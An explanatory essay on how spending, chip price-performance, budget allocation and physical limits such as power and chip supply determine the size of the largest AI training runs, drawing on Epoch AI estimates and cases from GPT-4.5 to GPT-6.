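# How ambition and willingness to spend set the size of the largest AI training runs

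## What a training run costs and how much of its growth is spending

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. A model starts as a very large set of numbers, called parameters, with arbitrary values. Computers feed it text, images or other data, compare its output with what the data contain, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this for weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips working in parallel. Most developers then add a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the computers adjust it according to the results. When training ends, the parameters stop changing, and the developer can copy the model and put it to use.

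Larger runs have tended to give better models, so the leading companies (including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI) have kept making them larger. Developers rarely publish how much computation they use, but the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI estimates it. According to its dashboard, *Trends in AI*, the computation used to train the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in all. Chips improved far more slowly, and developers got most of the increase by spending more. Are the largest runs as large as they are because of what companies, investors and states will pay, or would the supply of chips, electric power, data and technique have led to much the same sizes anyway?

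### Counting a run

The unit of size is the FLOP, one floating-point operation: a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. A run's training compute is the total FLOP it uses. The totals are so large that people write them in powers of ten, so that 1e26 means a 1 followed by 26 zeros. The total breaks down as follows:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of a chip × utilisation × time

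Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the run achieves in practice. It always falls well short of 100%, because chips spend time waiting for data, for each other, and for engineers to replace failed parts. One can also arrive at the same total from the side of the money:

training compute = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar

Both equations are true by definition. FLOP per dollar combines the chip's speed, its utilisation and its hourly price.

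A training run of 1e26 FLOP on Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, would cost about $140 million if an hour on one chip costs $2. The H100's peak speed is about 9.89e14 FLOP per second for the 16-bit numbers common in training. At 40% utilisation, it delivers about 4e14 FLOP per second, or 1.4e18 FLOP per hour. The run therefore takes about 70 million chip-hours, or about three months on 32,000 chips and one month on 100,000.

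That answer depends heavily on the assumed chip-hour price and utilisation. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, made the same conversion for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. For the main stage of training, they assumed a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour and a utilisation of 15% to 35%, on a chip with the H100's peak speed but slower memory and connections. On those assumptions, 1e26 FLOP could cost anything from $120 million to $560 million. They assumed lower utilisation for reinforcement learning, because the model has to generate attempts before they can be scored, and generating text leaves much of a chip idle. At 10% utilisation and $2 an hour, 1e26 FLOP costs about $560 million. Two runs with the same FLOP can therefore differ fourfold in price, and a developer who shifts effort into reinforcement learning will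 spend more per recorded FLOP.

### Three meanings of cost

The $140 million is what the run would cost a developer who rented the chips by the hour. A developer who owns the chips can calculate a similar figure by amortisation, counting only the value that the hardware loses during the run. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) did this in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* for 41 models released up to the end of 2023, each among the ten largest of its time. They took the purchase price of the hardware and reduced it for the hardware's age at the start of the run, assuming that hardware keeps about 72% of its value after a year. They then charged the run for further depreciation at the same rate, plus electricity. By this method, three months of training uses up about 8% of the hardware's value. The estimated cost was $40 million for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023,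 and $30 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Costs calculated from public cloud rental prices were about twice as high on average. Cottier and colleagues regarded those as overestimates because most large developers own their chips or have negotiated private rates.

Buying the cluster costs much more than using it for one run. The same paper estimates that the hardware behind GPT-4 cost $800 million to acquire, twenty times the amortised cost of the run. In the worked example, 32,000 H100s at $26,000 each, Epoch AI's price for 2025, cost over $830 million before servers, networking or a building. Up-front costs have since grown more than tenfold. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives $38 billion for a typical data centre with one gigawatt of power; an earlier Epoch AI estimate was $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. No single run has to cover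 the whole sum, because the chips are used for other work afterwards, but someone has to raise the money before the run can start.

A broader measure is the developer's total spending on R&D compute, which covers the final run that produces a released model as well as experiments, synthetic data and models that are never released. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, of which Denain and Wu attribute only around a tenth to final runs. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on it in 2025, out of total expenses of $9.7 billion. Headline figures for "AI compute spending" are usually broader still, because they include the cost of serving users. Epoch AI calculates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure of all kinds in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

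Someone who says a model "cost a billion dollars" may mean any of these. The amortised or rental cost is the right one for judging whether a run was worth its price, and the growth accounting below uses it. The capital cost matters more for determining who can compete and how much they stand to lose.

The cost of developing a model includes staff as well as chips and electricity. For GPT-3, Meta's OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, Cottier and colleagues added up the cost of computing for the entire development effort and the pay of the researchers and engineers. Staff pay, including shares in the company, made up 29% to 49% of the total. Energy made up only 2% to 6%, though electricity can still be scarce.

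### The record of run sizes

Epoch AI maintains the longest public list of training run sizes. On that list, GPT-3, released in May 2020, took 3.1e23 FLOP. GPT-4 took 2.1e25 less than three years later, and Gemini Ultra reached 5.0e25 in December 2023. In February 2025, xAI's Grok 3 became the first model on the list to pass 1e26, at 3.5e26, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 followed within days at 2.1e26. Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5.0e26 and was still the largest known run on the list as of September 2026. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, the record grew about 1,600-fold in a little over five years, or 4.2-fold a year.

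At $2 an hour and 40% utilisation, Grok 4's compute would rent for about $700 million. Dror Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which draws on Epoch AI's data, puts the amortised cost of the most expensive run to date at hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times that of GPT-4. The two figures are roughly consistent, since rental estimates tend to be about double amortised ones.

None of these sizes is reliable to two significant figures. When a developer publishes the number of parameters and the amount of data, or the number of chips and the length of the run, outsiders can estimate the compute by multiplication. When it publishes neither, Epoch AI has inferred a language model's compute by comparing its scores on standard tests with those of models of known size. In checks against models whose compute was known, this method missed by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the 90% range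 of the error reached a factor of five. An older Epoch AI list, which used the method for many models, put GPT-4.5 at 6.4e25 FLOP, less than a third of the later figure.

The method also fails for reasoning models, which do long calculations before they answer, because their scores depend on the amount of that computing as well as on their training. Reasoning models became the norm in 2025, just as developers were disclosing less. Epoch AI could say only that training for OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had probably passed 1e25 FLOP.

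Grok 4 is therefore the largest run with a published estimate, but it may not be the largest run. Informal estimates for the biggest models of early 2026, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos, are near 1e27 FLOP. They use the first identity with guessed inputs. About 300 megawatts' worth of chips have a combined peak speed of about 4e20 operations per second, so three months at 40% utilisation gives 1.3e27 FLOP. That peak speed is for 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 runs twice as fast as 16-bit, so part of the apparent increase over earlier runs comes from using lower-precision operations. Fivefold annual growth from Grok 4 would have led to about 1.7e27 FLOP by the spring of 2026, but the inputs are too rough to tell whether the trend has slowed.

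### How much of the growth is spending

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the compute used in the largest runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than elevenfold a year and 300,000-fold in total. Two months later, Carey (2018) replied in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that runs growing this fast would soon cost more than anyone could pay.

Growth did slow down. In a 2024 analysis, Epoch AI found that the ten largest models of the day had grown by about 4.2 times a year since 2018, and that the earlier rate was partly due to two Go-playing outliers, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, the last model in OpenAI's series. Epoch AI tentatively suggested that until about 2018 researchers had been running experiments that were small for the hardware available, so they could scale up quickly once they saw that scaling worked. On this account, going past roughly 1e22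 FLOP required large dedicated clusters, which took money and better chips.

How much of the growth since then is money? Since compute equals dollars times FLOP per dollar, the growth factor of compute is the product of the growth factors of the other two. Factors multiply, so one has to take logarithms before dividing up the credit. With compute growing 5 times a year and the cost of a run 3.5 times, the share of spending is

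ln 3.5 / ln 5 = 1.25 / 1.61 ≈ 78%

and the remaining 22% belongs to FLOP per dollar, which must have grown by 5 / 3.5, or about 1.43 times a year. Direct measurements of price-performance, the computing power that a dollar of hardware buys, land close to that. The inputs come from different periods, however, and some are much firmer than others.

| What grew | Growth per year | Period | 90% range | Estimate by |
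|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute, leading language models | 5× | since 2020 | 4–6× | Epoch AI |
| Compute, ten largest models | 4.2× | 2018 to May 2024 | 3.6–4.9× | Epoch AI |
| Cost of a run | 3.5× | not stated | none given | Epoch AI |
| Amortised cost, ten largest models | 2.4× | 2016 to 2023 | 2.0–2.9× | Cottier and colleagues |
| Computing power per dollar of chips sold | 1.49× | 2023 to 2025 | 1.36–1.66× | Epoch AI |

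The weakest input is the 3.5 figure, which has no error range. Even if it is exactly right, the uncertainty in compute growth means that spending could account for anywhere from 70% to 90% of that growth. Starting from price-performance and attributing the rest of compute growth to spending avoids the 3.5 figure. If price-performance improves by a factor of 1.49 a year, spending accounts for 75% of the growth, or 69% to 81% across the range of that estimate. An older price-performance figure of 1.35 times a year, which Epoch AI used in a study of how long runs last, gives 81%.

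The figures of Cottier and colleagues give a lower share. Cost grew 2.4 times a year and compute 4.2 times, so spending accounts for only 61% of the growth in compute. But the low rate depends partly on Google's in-house chips, whose cost outsiders have to guess. Without them, cost grew 3.0 times a year and the share rises to 77%. The end points of the record, GPT-4 and Grok 4, give another rough check. Compute rose about 24-fold between them. If Grok 4 is also the costliest run on Poleg's chart, cost rose about tenfold, and spending accounts for some 72% of the increase. About three-quarters seems a fair summary, and anything much below 60% would be hard to get from these data. Epoch AI also attributes most of the growth in training compute since 2010 to increased spending.

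Spending's share of growth also varies from year to year, mostly with Nvidia's product cycle, and an average over several years hides this. Price-performance improved only about 6% a year from the start of 2023 to the middle of 2024, because most buyers were still getting the same chip, the H100. Then Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, took over the market, and price-performance began roughly doubling each year. If compute grew fivefold a year throughout, spending accounted for about 96% of growth in the first period and 57% in the second. The dates of both periods are approximate because training runs lag behind chip purchases.

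The growth can also be divided using the first identity, into chips, speed and time. For leading models since 2018, Epoch AI estimated that the number of chips in a run grew by a factor of 1.69 a year (10th to 90th percentile: 1.50 to 1.91), the length of the run by 1.53 (1.37 to 1.71) and the speed of each chip by 1.41 (1.36 to 1.48). On a logarithmic scale, more chips account for about 40% of the growth, longer runs for a third and faster chips for the rest. Utilisation may also have improved by a factor of about 1.1 a year, but only 22 models had usable data and the range includes no improvement. Among the five largest models of the day, rather than the ten largest, the number of chips accounted for nearly half of the growth.

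Spending accounts for more of the growth than the 40% credited to "more chips", because longer runs also cost money. A developer who rents pays for every extra hour, and one who owns the cluster gives up whatever else it could have done with those hours. Chip-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the length of the run, grew about 2.6 times a year and make up roughly 73% of the total. Some of the contribution of better chips is also spending, because faster chips have higher prices. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip, costs about 5.5 times the launch price of the 2016 P100 and delivers some 200 times the performance. The two ways of dividing the growth therefore agree fairly well once longer runs and higher chip prices are counted as spending.

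Lengthening a training run raises its rental or amortised cost but requires no new hardware. Epoch AI estimates that run length has grown by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020, but economics limits how long a run can usefully last. If runs stop getting longer, developers who want training compute to keep growing at the same pace will have to make up the difference with more chips, which will require more capital.

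### From accounting to causes

The 78% is an accounting figure. Quite different causes could produce the same figure, so it does not establish that willingness to spend caused three-quarters of the growth.

Spending, compute and FLOP per dollar could follow exactly the same paths whether the largest training run is limited by chip supply or by funding. If factories can make only so many chips a year, developers who are willing to spend more bid up the price. Recorded spending rises and the extra money goes to the sellers, but the largest run can't exceed what the chip supply allows. Greater willingness to spend would make the run larger if factories could fill any order at a constant price and developers were limited only by what their investors would provide. How much compute a dollar buys also depends partly on bargaining. Google's v6e chip gave about 2.6 times as much computing power per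 dollar as the average chip sold at the end of 2025, in part because Google pays its manufacturing partners close to cost, while most other buyers pay Nvidia's margin.

Spending also responds to technical progress. Developers put money into large runs because experience and the regularities known as scaling laws led them to expect that more compute would give a better model. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over the preceding decade came from greater scale. If the returns had been poor, presumably nobody would have paid. Cheaper compute can also raise spending, since a company may spend more when better chips give it more compute per dollar. That increase is then counted as spending, even though better chips prompted it. Money still matters, but the 22% attributed to FLOP per dollar could seriously understate what technical progress contributed.

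What the causal question needs is the idea of a binding constraint, which is the limit whose relaxation would make the largest run bigger. Imagine that each limit, taken by itself, would permit a run up to a certain size: money up to one size, chips up to another, and so on for power, data and technique. The largest run can then be only as big as the smallest of those sizes. The limit that sets the smallest size binds, and the others are slack, meaning that one could relax any of them a little without changing anything. (This is a simplification, because money can buy some relief from the other limits.)

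To work out what sets the size of the largest run, we can ask how much bigger it would have been if everyone paying for it had been willing to pay twice as much, while chip factories, power grids, stocks of data and engineering knowledge stayed the same. If the run would have been twice as big, willingness to spend was the binding constraint over that whole range, and if it would have been no bigger, something else was. An answer in between could mean that part of the extra money went into higher prices, or that the run grew until it met the next limit.

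Halving willingness to spend may not have the opposite effect of doubling it. If the available money and chips each permit a run of about the same size, doubling the money does not make the run larger, because chips still limit it, but halving the money halves the run. It may therefore be true both that the supply of chips prevents larger runs and that a loss of investor enthusiasm would shrink them.

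The counterfactual also needs a time horizon. Over a month, the stock of chips and power is fixed. Over several years, money can build factories, substations and buildings. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so the hardware that limits a run in 2026 depends considerably on what somebody was willing to pay for in 2024. Even when more money could not enlarge a run within a month, earlier spending decisions may have set its limit.

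The largest known data centre in November 2026 was Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to SpaceXAI, the successor of xAI. Its chips have a combined peak speed equal to about 1.5 million H100s. At 40% utilisation, they could match Grok 4's total training compute in about ten days and perform nearly 5e27 FLOP in three months, ten times the published record. This assumes that one run could use the entire site and that the chips would work together efficiently at that scale, and neither is certain. Even so, a shortage of installed chips is unlikely to limit a run to 5e26 FLOP. Runs of that size are small enough that a company with such a site has to decide how much of it to give one model.

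## How a company's budget becomes one large run

No company has reported giving a site the size of Colossus 2 to a single model for three months. Between a developer's compute budget and its largest run there are three decisions about how to divide the money:

largest run = compute budget × share for R&D × share of R&D for final runs × share of final runs for the largest one

Rough numbers exist for each term for OpenAI in 2024. The company spent about $6.8 billion on compute, 74% of it on R&D. About a tenth of the R&D money went to final training runs, and GPT-4.5 probably accounted for four-fifths of that tenth. The largest run therefore probably cost a little under $400 million, or 6% of the year's compute bill. Any of these three shares can change as the budget grows.

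### Serving users or building models

Developers serve customers and build models on much the same chips, so the two uses compete for them. Epoch AI has collected figures for OpenAI and three other developers from press reports and share-offering documents.

| Developer | Period | R&D compute | Inference compute | R&D share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5.0 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
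| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax | January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai | January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

The OpenAI figures are partly estimates. They come from documents that investors saw in September 2024, so they include a projection for the last quarter of the year. The documents also listed $1 billion of research compute as one year's portion of a cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed this meant two years, so it counted $2 billion.

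OpenAI's R&D share then fell. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, when it was serving around a billion users. Anthropic's growth did not have the same effect. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026), Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on R&D and an estimated less than a third on serving customers. However, Anthropic's spending includes the computing behind the Claude models that Amazon and Google sell to their own customers, while OpenAI, before 2026, did not pay for the equivalent at Microsoft. Counting this computing for both companies would raise OpenAI's inference share.

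### Experiments and final runs

Much R&D compute goes to experiments and other work that customers never see. Companies run experiments because they want to know that they have the algorithm right before they bet on a large run, according to Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Experiments compete with the final run for compute, but they also make that run better. A developer that moved its whole R&D budget into the final run would get a larger model trained with a worse algorithm.

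Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took 9.6% of R&D spending at OpenAI in 2024, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. When the two Chinese companies listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, they disclosed twelve-month R&D compute spending of $141 million at MiniMax and $216 million at Z.ai.

Neither company published the cost of its final runs, so Denain and Wu inferred it from FLOP. Companies pay for a model's development some months before they release it, so they matched each year of spending with the models released in a year that began one quarter later. They then converted each model's estimated FLOP into dollars, using the chip's peak speed, its utilisation and an hourly price. Because outsiders know neither the utilisation nor the price, they drew both at random 50,000 times from ranges they thought plausible and looked at the spread of the results. In each draw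 they applied the same price and utilisation assumptions to every model, which widens the final range because errors for different models cannot cancel out.

For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI had better evidence about the cluster than about the FLOP. Some of the cluster evidence came from satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona. Epoch AI assumed that 40,000 to 100,000 H100s ran for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. The middle of those ranges gives about 185 million chip-hours and just under $400 million. That number of chip-hours fits the 2.1e26 FLOP on Epoch AI's current list better than the older estimate of 6.4e25. The current figure implies 32% utilisation, while the older one implies about 10%, which is hard to believe for a run that was mostly ordinary training.

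The results for the Chinese companies are given to one decimal place but are much less certain than that. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu put the cost of its final run at $18 million, with a 90% range of $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2% (90% range: 6.4% to 23.5%), close to Z.ai's. That figure is a lower bound, because the calculation removes the Hailuo models from the final runs but keeps the research for them in the R&D total. The write-up is also inconsistent about utilisation during reinforcement learning, which is 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix. The appendix's range would make that stage about three times as expensive.

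Three companies would be weak evidence even if the figures were exact. Two of them spent less than a twentieth of what OpenAI did, and there is only one year of data for each. Z.ai's total leaves out the hardware it owns, so final runs probably made up a smaller share of its spending than the figures show. Whether a run counts as final also depends on a business decision, because the cost of a very large run counts as exploration if the company shelves the model. Denain and Wu had expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs, since they can copy what works and skip some experiments. MiniMax fits that expectation, but Z.ai doesn't.

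The exact percentages are less certain than the finding that final runs take a minority of the money. Even with the highest estimates of chip count, duration and price combined, GPT-4.5's run cost $1.2 billion, or 24% of OpenAI's spending on R&D compute. Final runs would have a larger share if measured in FLOP, because failed jobs and waiting time lower the utilisation of experiments. If experiments had half the utilisation of final runs, final runs that took 9.6% of the spending would account for about 17% of the operations.

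### What the whole fleet could do

By the end of 2025, five developers each had enough computing power for a training run several times the size of Grok 4's. Epoch AI estimates how much each of them used, including both owned and rented chips. The last two columns below assume that a developer put all of it into one 90-day run, at 40% utilisation and $2 per hour for each H100-equivalent.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% range | FLOP in 90 days | Rental cost |
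|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 5.4e27 | $7.5 billion |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 4.9e27 | $6.8 billion |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 3.7e27 | $5.1 billion |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 3.1e27 | $4.3 billion |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 1.9e27 | $2.7 billion |

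OpenAI's number rests on the best evidence of the three largest. The company disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power at the end of 2025. As Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) sets out, the estimate assumes that OpenAI's new chips each year matched the mix that Nvidia was selling, and converts power into chips at the wattage of each type. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion gives 1.64 million. The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because both labs share their parent companies' chips with advertising and other businesses. For OpenAI, the sum is

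1.74 million × 9.89e14 FLOP per second × 0.4 × 7.78 million seconds ≈ 5.4e27 FLOP

This uses the H100's 16-bit speed. A run entirely in 8-bit arithmetic could reach about 1e28.

The $7.5 billion is less than half of OpenAI's 2025 cloud bill, so OpenAI could in some sense have paid for such a run. But it would have had to shut down ChatGPT for three months, and its researchers would have had no chips for experiments, including those needed to prepare a run ten times larger than any before it. The chips were also spread across several sites. OpenAI rents from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, among others, and even Anthropic's main campus, in Indiana, held only about 470,000 of the company's 1.19 million H100-equivalents. Training across distant sites is possible but less efficient.

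The shares from the start of this section account for most of the gap. If half the fleet serves users, and final runs get a tenth of the rest, 90 days yields about 2.6e26 FLOP, slightly more than GPT-4.5. A developer can do better by bunching, that is, by giving final runs more of the fleet in one quarter and less in the others. A whole year's allowance for final runs, spent on one model, would come to about 1e27. (This applies OpenAI's division of R&D in 2024 to its fleet at the end of 2025, so it is only a rough guide.)

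In comments to the publication Transformer, Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, made a similar argument about an actual decision at OpenAI. The company had perhaps 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and a run of 1e27 FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 of them, probably more. Tying up around half of the company's chips for three months would, in You's words, "be pretty irresponsible."

A developer can also divide its budget for final runs among several models. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that the largest site of the time could complete more than 20 runs of GPT-4's size in a month. Together they would use at least 4.2e26 FLOP, nearly as much as Grok 4's training. In the year to March 2025, OpenAI trained GPT-4o, a smaller version of it, the video model Sora Turbo and several reasoning models, as well as GPT-4.5. It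 still put most of its final-run spending into the largest model that year, but not the following year.

### Why GPT-5 was smaller than GPT-4.5

GPT-4.5 disappointed people when it came out in February 2025. In You's view, OpenAI itself thought it worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. OpenAI had probably begun the run as an attempt at GPT-5. Until then, each whole-numbered GPT had used about 100 times the compute of the one before, and another such increase would have taken more than 1e27 FLOP. The GPT-5 that OpenAI released in August 2025 very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5, even though OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

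Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the decrease to a change in the relative returns on two stages of training. In pre-training, a model learns to predict a very large body of text. Post-training is everything after that, including reinforcement learning. Until 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much compute in pre-training as in post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found the methods behind reasoning models, and tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute.

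Suppose a company spends $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. Tripling post-training would cost another $4 million, compared with another $400 million for pre-training. If the gains were similar, it would expand post-training first. Epoch AI estimates that the new methods let a developer cut pre-training about tenfold and get the same performance, so $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training would match the original model. It warns that the factor of ten comes from limited data and varies between tests, and the dollar amounts are only illustrative.

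These returns explain how a smaller run could beat GPT-4.5. Applying the new methods to GPT-4.5 could have produced a still better model, but a larger model needs more compute for every word it generates, which makes each reinforcement learning experiment slower and more expensive. OpenAI would also have needed more high-quality tasks than it had. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and people had been expecting a GPT-5 since late 2023. Epoch AI concludes that OpenAI scaled post-training as far as it could on a smaller model in the time it had. This account is an outsider's reconstruction that OpenAI has not confirmed, but it fits the sequence of events well.

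Serving costs may have pushed in the same direction, since a larger model costs more each time a customer uses it. Epoch AI doubts that this mattered much, because OpenAI could have trained a large model and then used its outputs to train a cheaper one. Still, enlarging pre-training takes chips away from post-training and inference, and then makes both more expensive for as long as the company uses the model. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology describes the choice as a three-way trade-off between pre-training, post-training and inference. In 2025 this trade-off favoured post-training and inference.

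xAI went the other way. Grok 4, which came out a month before GPT-5, cost around $500 million to train by Epoch AI's estimate, and it was more than twice the size of GPT-4.5. Yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Lohn thinks that xAI "tried to brute force their way to a result", and adds: "Algorithms are hard, and money is costly, but easy."

The companies differed in technique as well as spending, and nobody outside xAI knows how good a smaller Grok 4 would have been, so this comparison doesn't show how much the extra compute helped. According to Lohn, xAI's spending made up for algorithmic improvements it lacked. If so, the money brought a company founded only in 2023 to rough parity with the leaders. That may have been worth $500 million to xAI, even though the same sum would have been poorly spent at OpenAI.

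GPT-5 was part of a wider pause in the growth of training compute. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its compute. Larger models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, did not clearly outperform their rivals.

### GPT-6 and the return to larger runs

In September 2025, Epoch AI predicted that the fall in training compute would be temporary and that GPT-6 would probably use more than GPT-4.5. Scaling up post-training could take less compute than scaling up pre-training only while post-training was small. By one estimate, developers were increasing post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that pace, post-training that begins at 1% of pre-training equals it after eight months, and tripling it then takes as much compute as tripling pre-training. OpenAI was also about to receive many more chips. Epoch AI hedged the forecast because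 a shortage of good text or of reinforcement learning tasks might limit the size of runs. It also noted that "training compute" was becoming harder to define, because it is unclear whether to count a large model's training when that model generates the data for a smaller one.

OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the company called the model's training run its largest ever, on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said it was the company's first run to use more than 100,000 GPUs but would not discuss the model's architecture. OpenAI has not published the run's length or total FLOP.

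PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest model* cites a post by Nvidia's chief executive that names Grace Blackwell hardware. (The article mentions 100,000 server racks at one point, but a rack of this type holds 72 GPUs, so the figure must refer to GPUs.) Epoch AI rates one such GPU, the GB200, at 2.53 H100-equivalents, so 100,000 of them would equal about 250,000 H100s, or 2.5 to 6 times the cluster that trained GPT-4.5. Running them for ninety days at 40% utilisation would give about 7.8e26 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic and twice that in 8-bit.

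The prediction therefore looks right. GPT-6 could have used less compute than GPT-4.5 only if a run at that speed ended within about 24 days and OpenAI meant something other than compute by "largest". It is less clear whether the old rate of growth has returned. The two releases were eighteen months apart, so growth of five times a year would have raised compute about elevenfold, to around 2.4e27 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, the cluster would have needed nine months to do that in 16-bit arithmetic, or four and a half months in 8-bit. You had told Transformer not to expect a pre-training run of 1e27 FLOP before 2027, and GPT-6 does not clearly contradict that either, since some of its compute went into reinforcement learning.

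Huang also wrote that another 400,000 GPUs were on the way. If they are the same type and OpenAI uses all of them to train one model for 90 days, the run would total about 3e27 FLOP. It is again unclear whether OpenAI will allocate them that way.

### Budgets and runs can move apart

Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If the three shares stayed constant and a dollar bought 1.43 times as much compute each year, Anthropic's largest run would grow 5.7-fold a year and OpenAI's 4.3-fold. The long-run trend of about fivefold a year falls between those rates, so over a long enough period total budgets may be a fair guide to the size of the largest run.

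Over a year or two, a company's compute budget can be a bad guide to the size of its largest run. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's compute bill more than doubled, but its flagship run shrank. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about seven times its 2024 bill. The computing power behind its flagship run rose only about fourfold from 2024 to 2026. GPT-4.5's cluster was probably between a fifth and a half of OpenAI's computing power in mid-2024. GPT-6's was about 15% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025, and presumably less of what it had by the time it trained the model.

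A company's willingness to spend on AI depends on what investors and managers expect from everything it does with its chips, while its willingness to spend on one large run depends on whether the next dollar is more useful there than in experiments, post-training or serving customers. A new technique can change that comparison within months. Doubling the money investors provide would double the largest run only if the extra money didn't change how the run compares with those other uses.

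The largest run can also benefit when compute is short. Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI was "so compute bottlenecked" in 2026 that it had to choose among its projects, and it cancelled Sora, its video product, to concentrate on others. A company whose funding fell might likewise protect its largest run for a while by cutting its other projects.

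## The physical limits that money meets

Even a company with OpenAI's budget could run short of compute in 2026. A developer with the money for a larger run still has to obtain more chips, electricity, buildings and data, which suppliers need anywhere from a few weeks to five years to provide. Spending more hardly changes a few other limits, such as the speed of a signal in a cable.

Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimated how large a training run each limit would allow by the end of the decade, leaving aside whether anyone would pay for it. It found that a run of about 2e29 FLOP, or 400 times Grok 4's training compute, would be possible. Training compute was growing fourfold a year, which would lead to runs of that size by 2030, so Epoch AI concluded that the trend could last until then. It expected power to become the tightest limit, followed by chips. The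 ceilings in the table below are from that study, and the last two columns are a judgement based on the lead times discussed in the rest of this section.

| Limit | Available to one run by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) | Does money move it within one year? | Within three years? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 gigawatts | 1e28–3e29 | Little | Yes |
| Power across many US sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2e28–2e30 | Little | Yes |
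| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 1e29–5e30 | Only by outbidding other buyers | Partly |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6e28–2e32 | Partly | Partly |
| Links between sites | 4–20 petabits per second | 3e29–2e31 | Partly | Yes |
| Delay inside a cluster | 290–440 microseconds per layer | 3e30–1e32 | No | Only with new designs |
| Length of a run | 2–9 months | Assumed throughout | No | No |

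The power and chip ceilings are generous in assuming that the best-supplied company holds about a third of the total and puts 80% of its share into one run, or 26% of the total. No developer has come near that. GPT-6's cluster had about 250,000 H100-equivalents, around 1.5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If the leading developer of 2030 also used 1.5%, the middle estimate for chips would fall from 9e29 FLOP to about 5e28. Later work by Epoch AI also found that AI's power demand was split roughly equally between training, experiments and inference, far from the 80% assumed for a single run.

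*AI in 2030* nevertheless repeated Epoch AI's main conclusion that growth could continue to the end of the decade. It listed investor sentiment, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy among the most likely causes of a slowdown.

### Chips and memory

An AI chip combines processors cut from silicon wafers with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and a step called advanced packaging joins them. Wafers were plentiful in 2024. The two million H100s expected that year would use only about 5% of the relevant capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. Packaging and memory were scarce, though TSMC was more than doubling its packaging capacity within a year. Epoch AI therefore expected AI chip production to grow by 30% to 100% a year.

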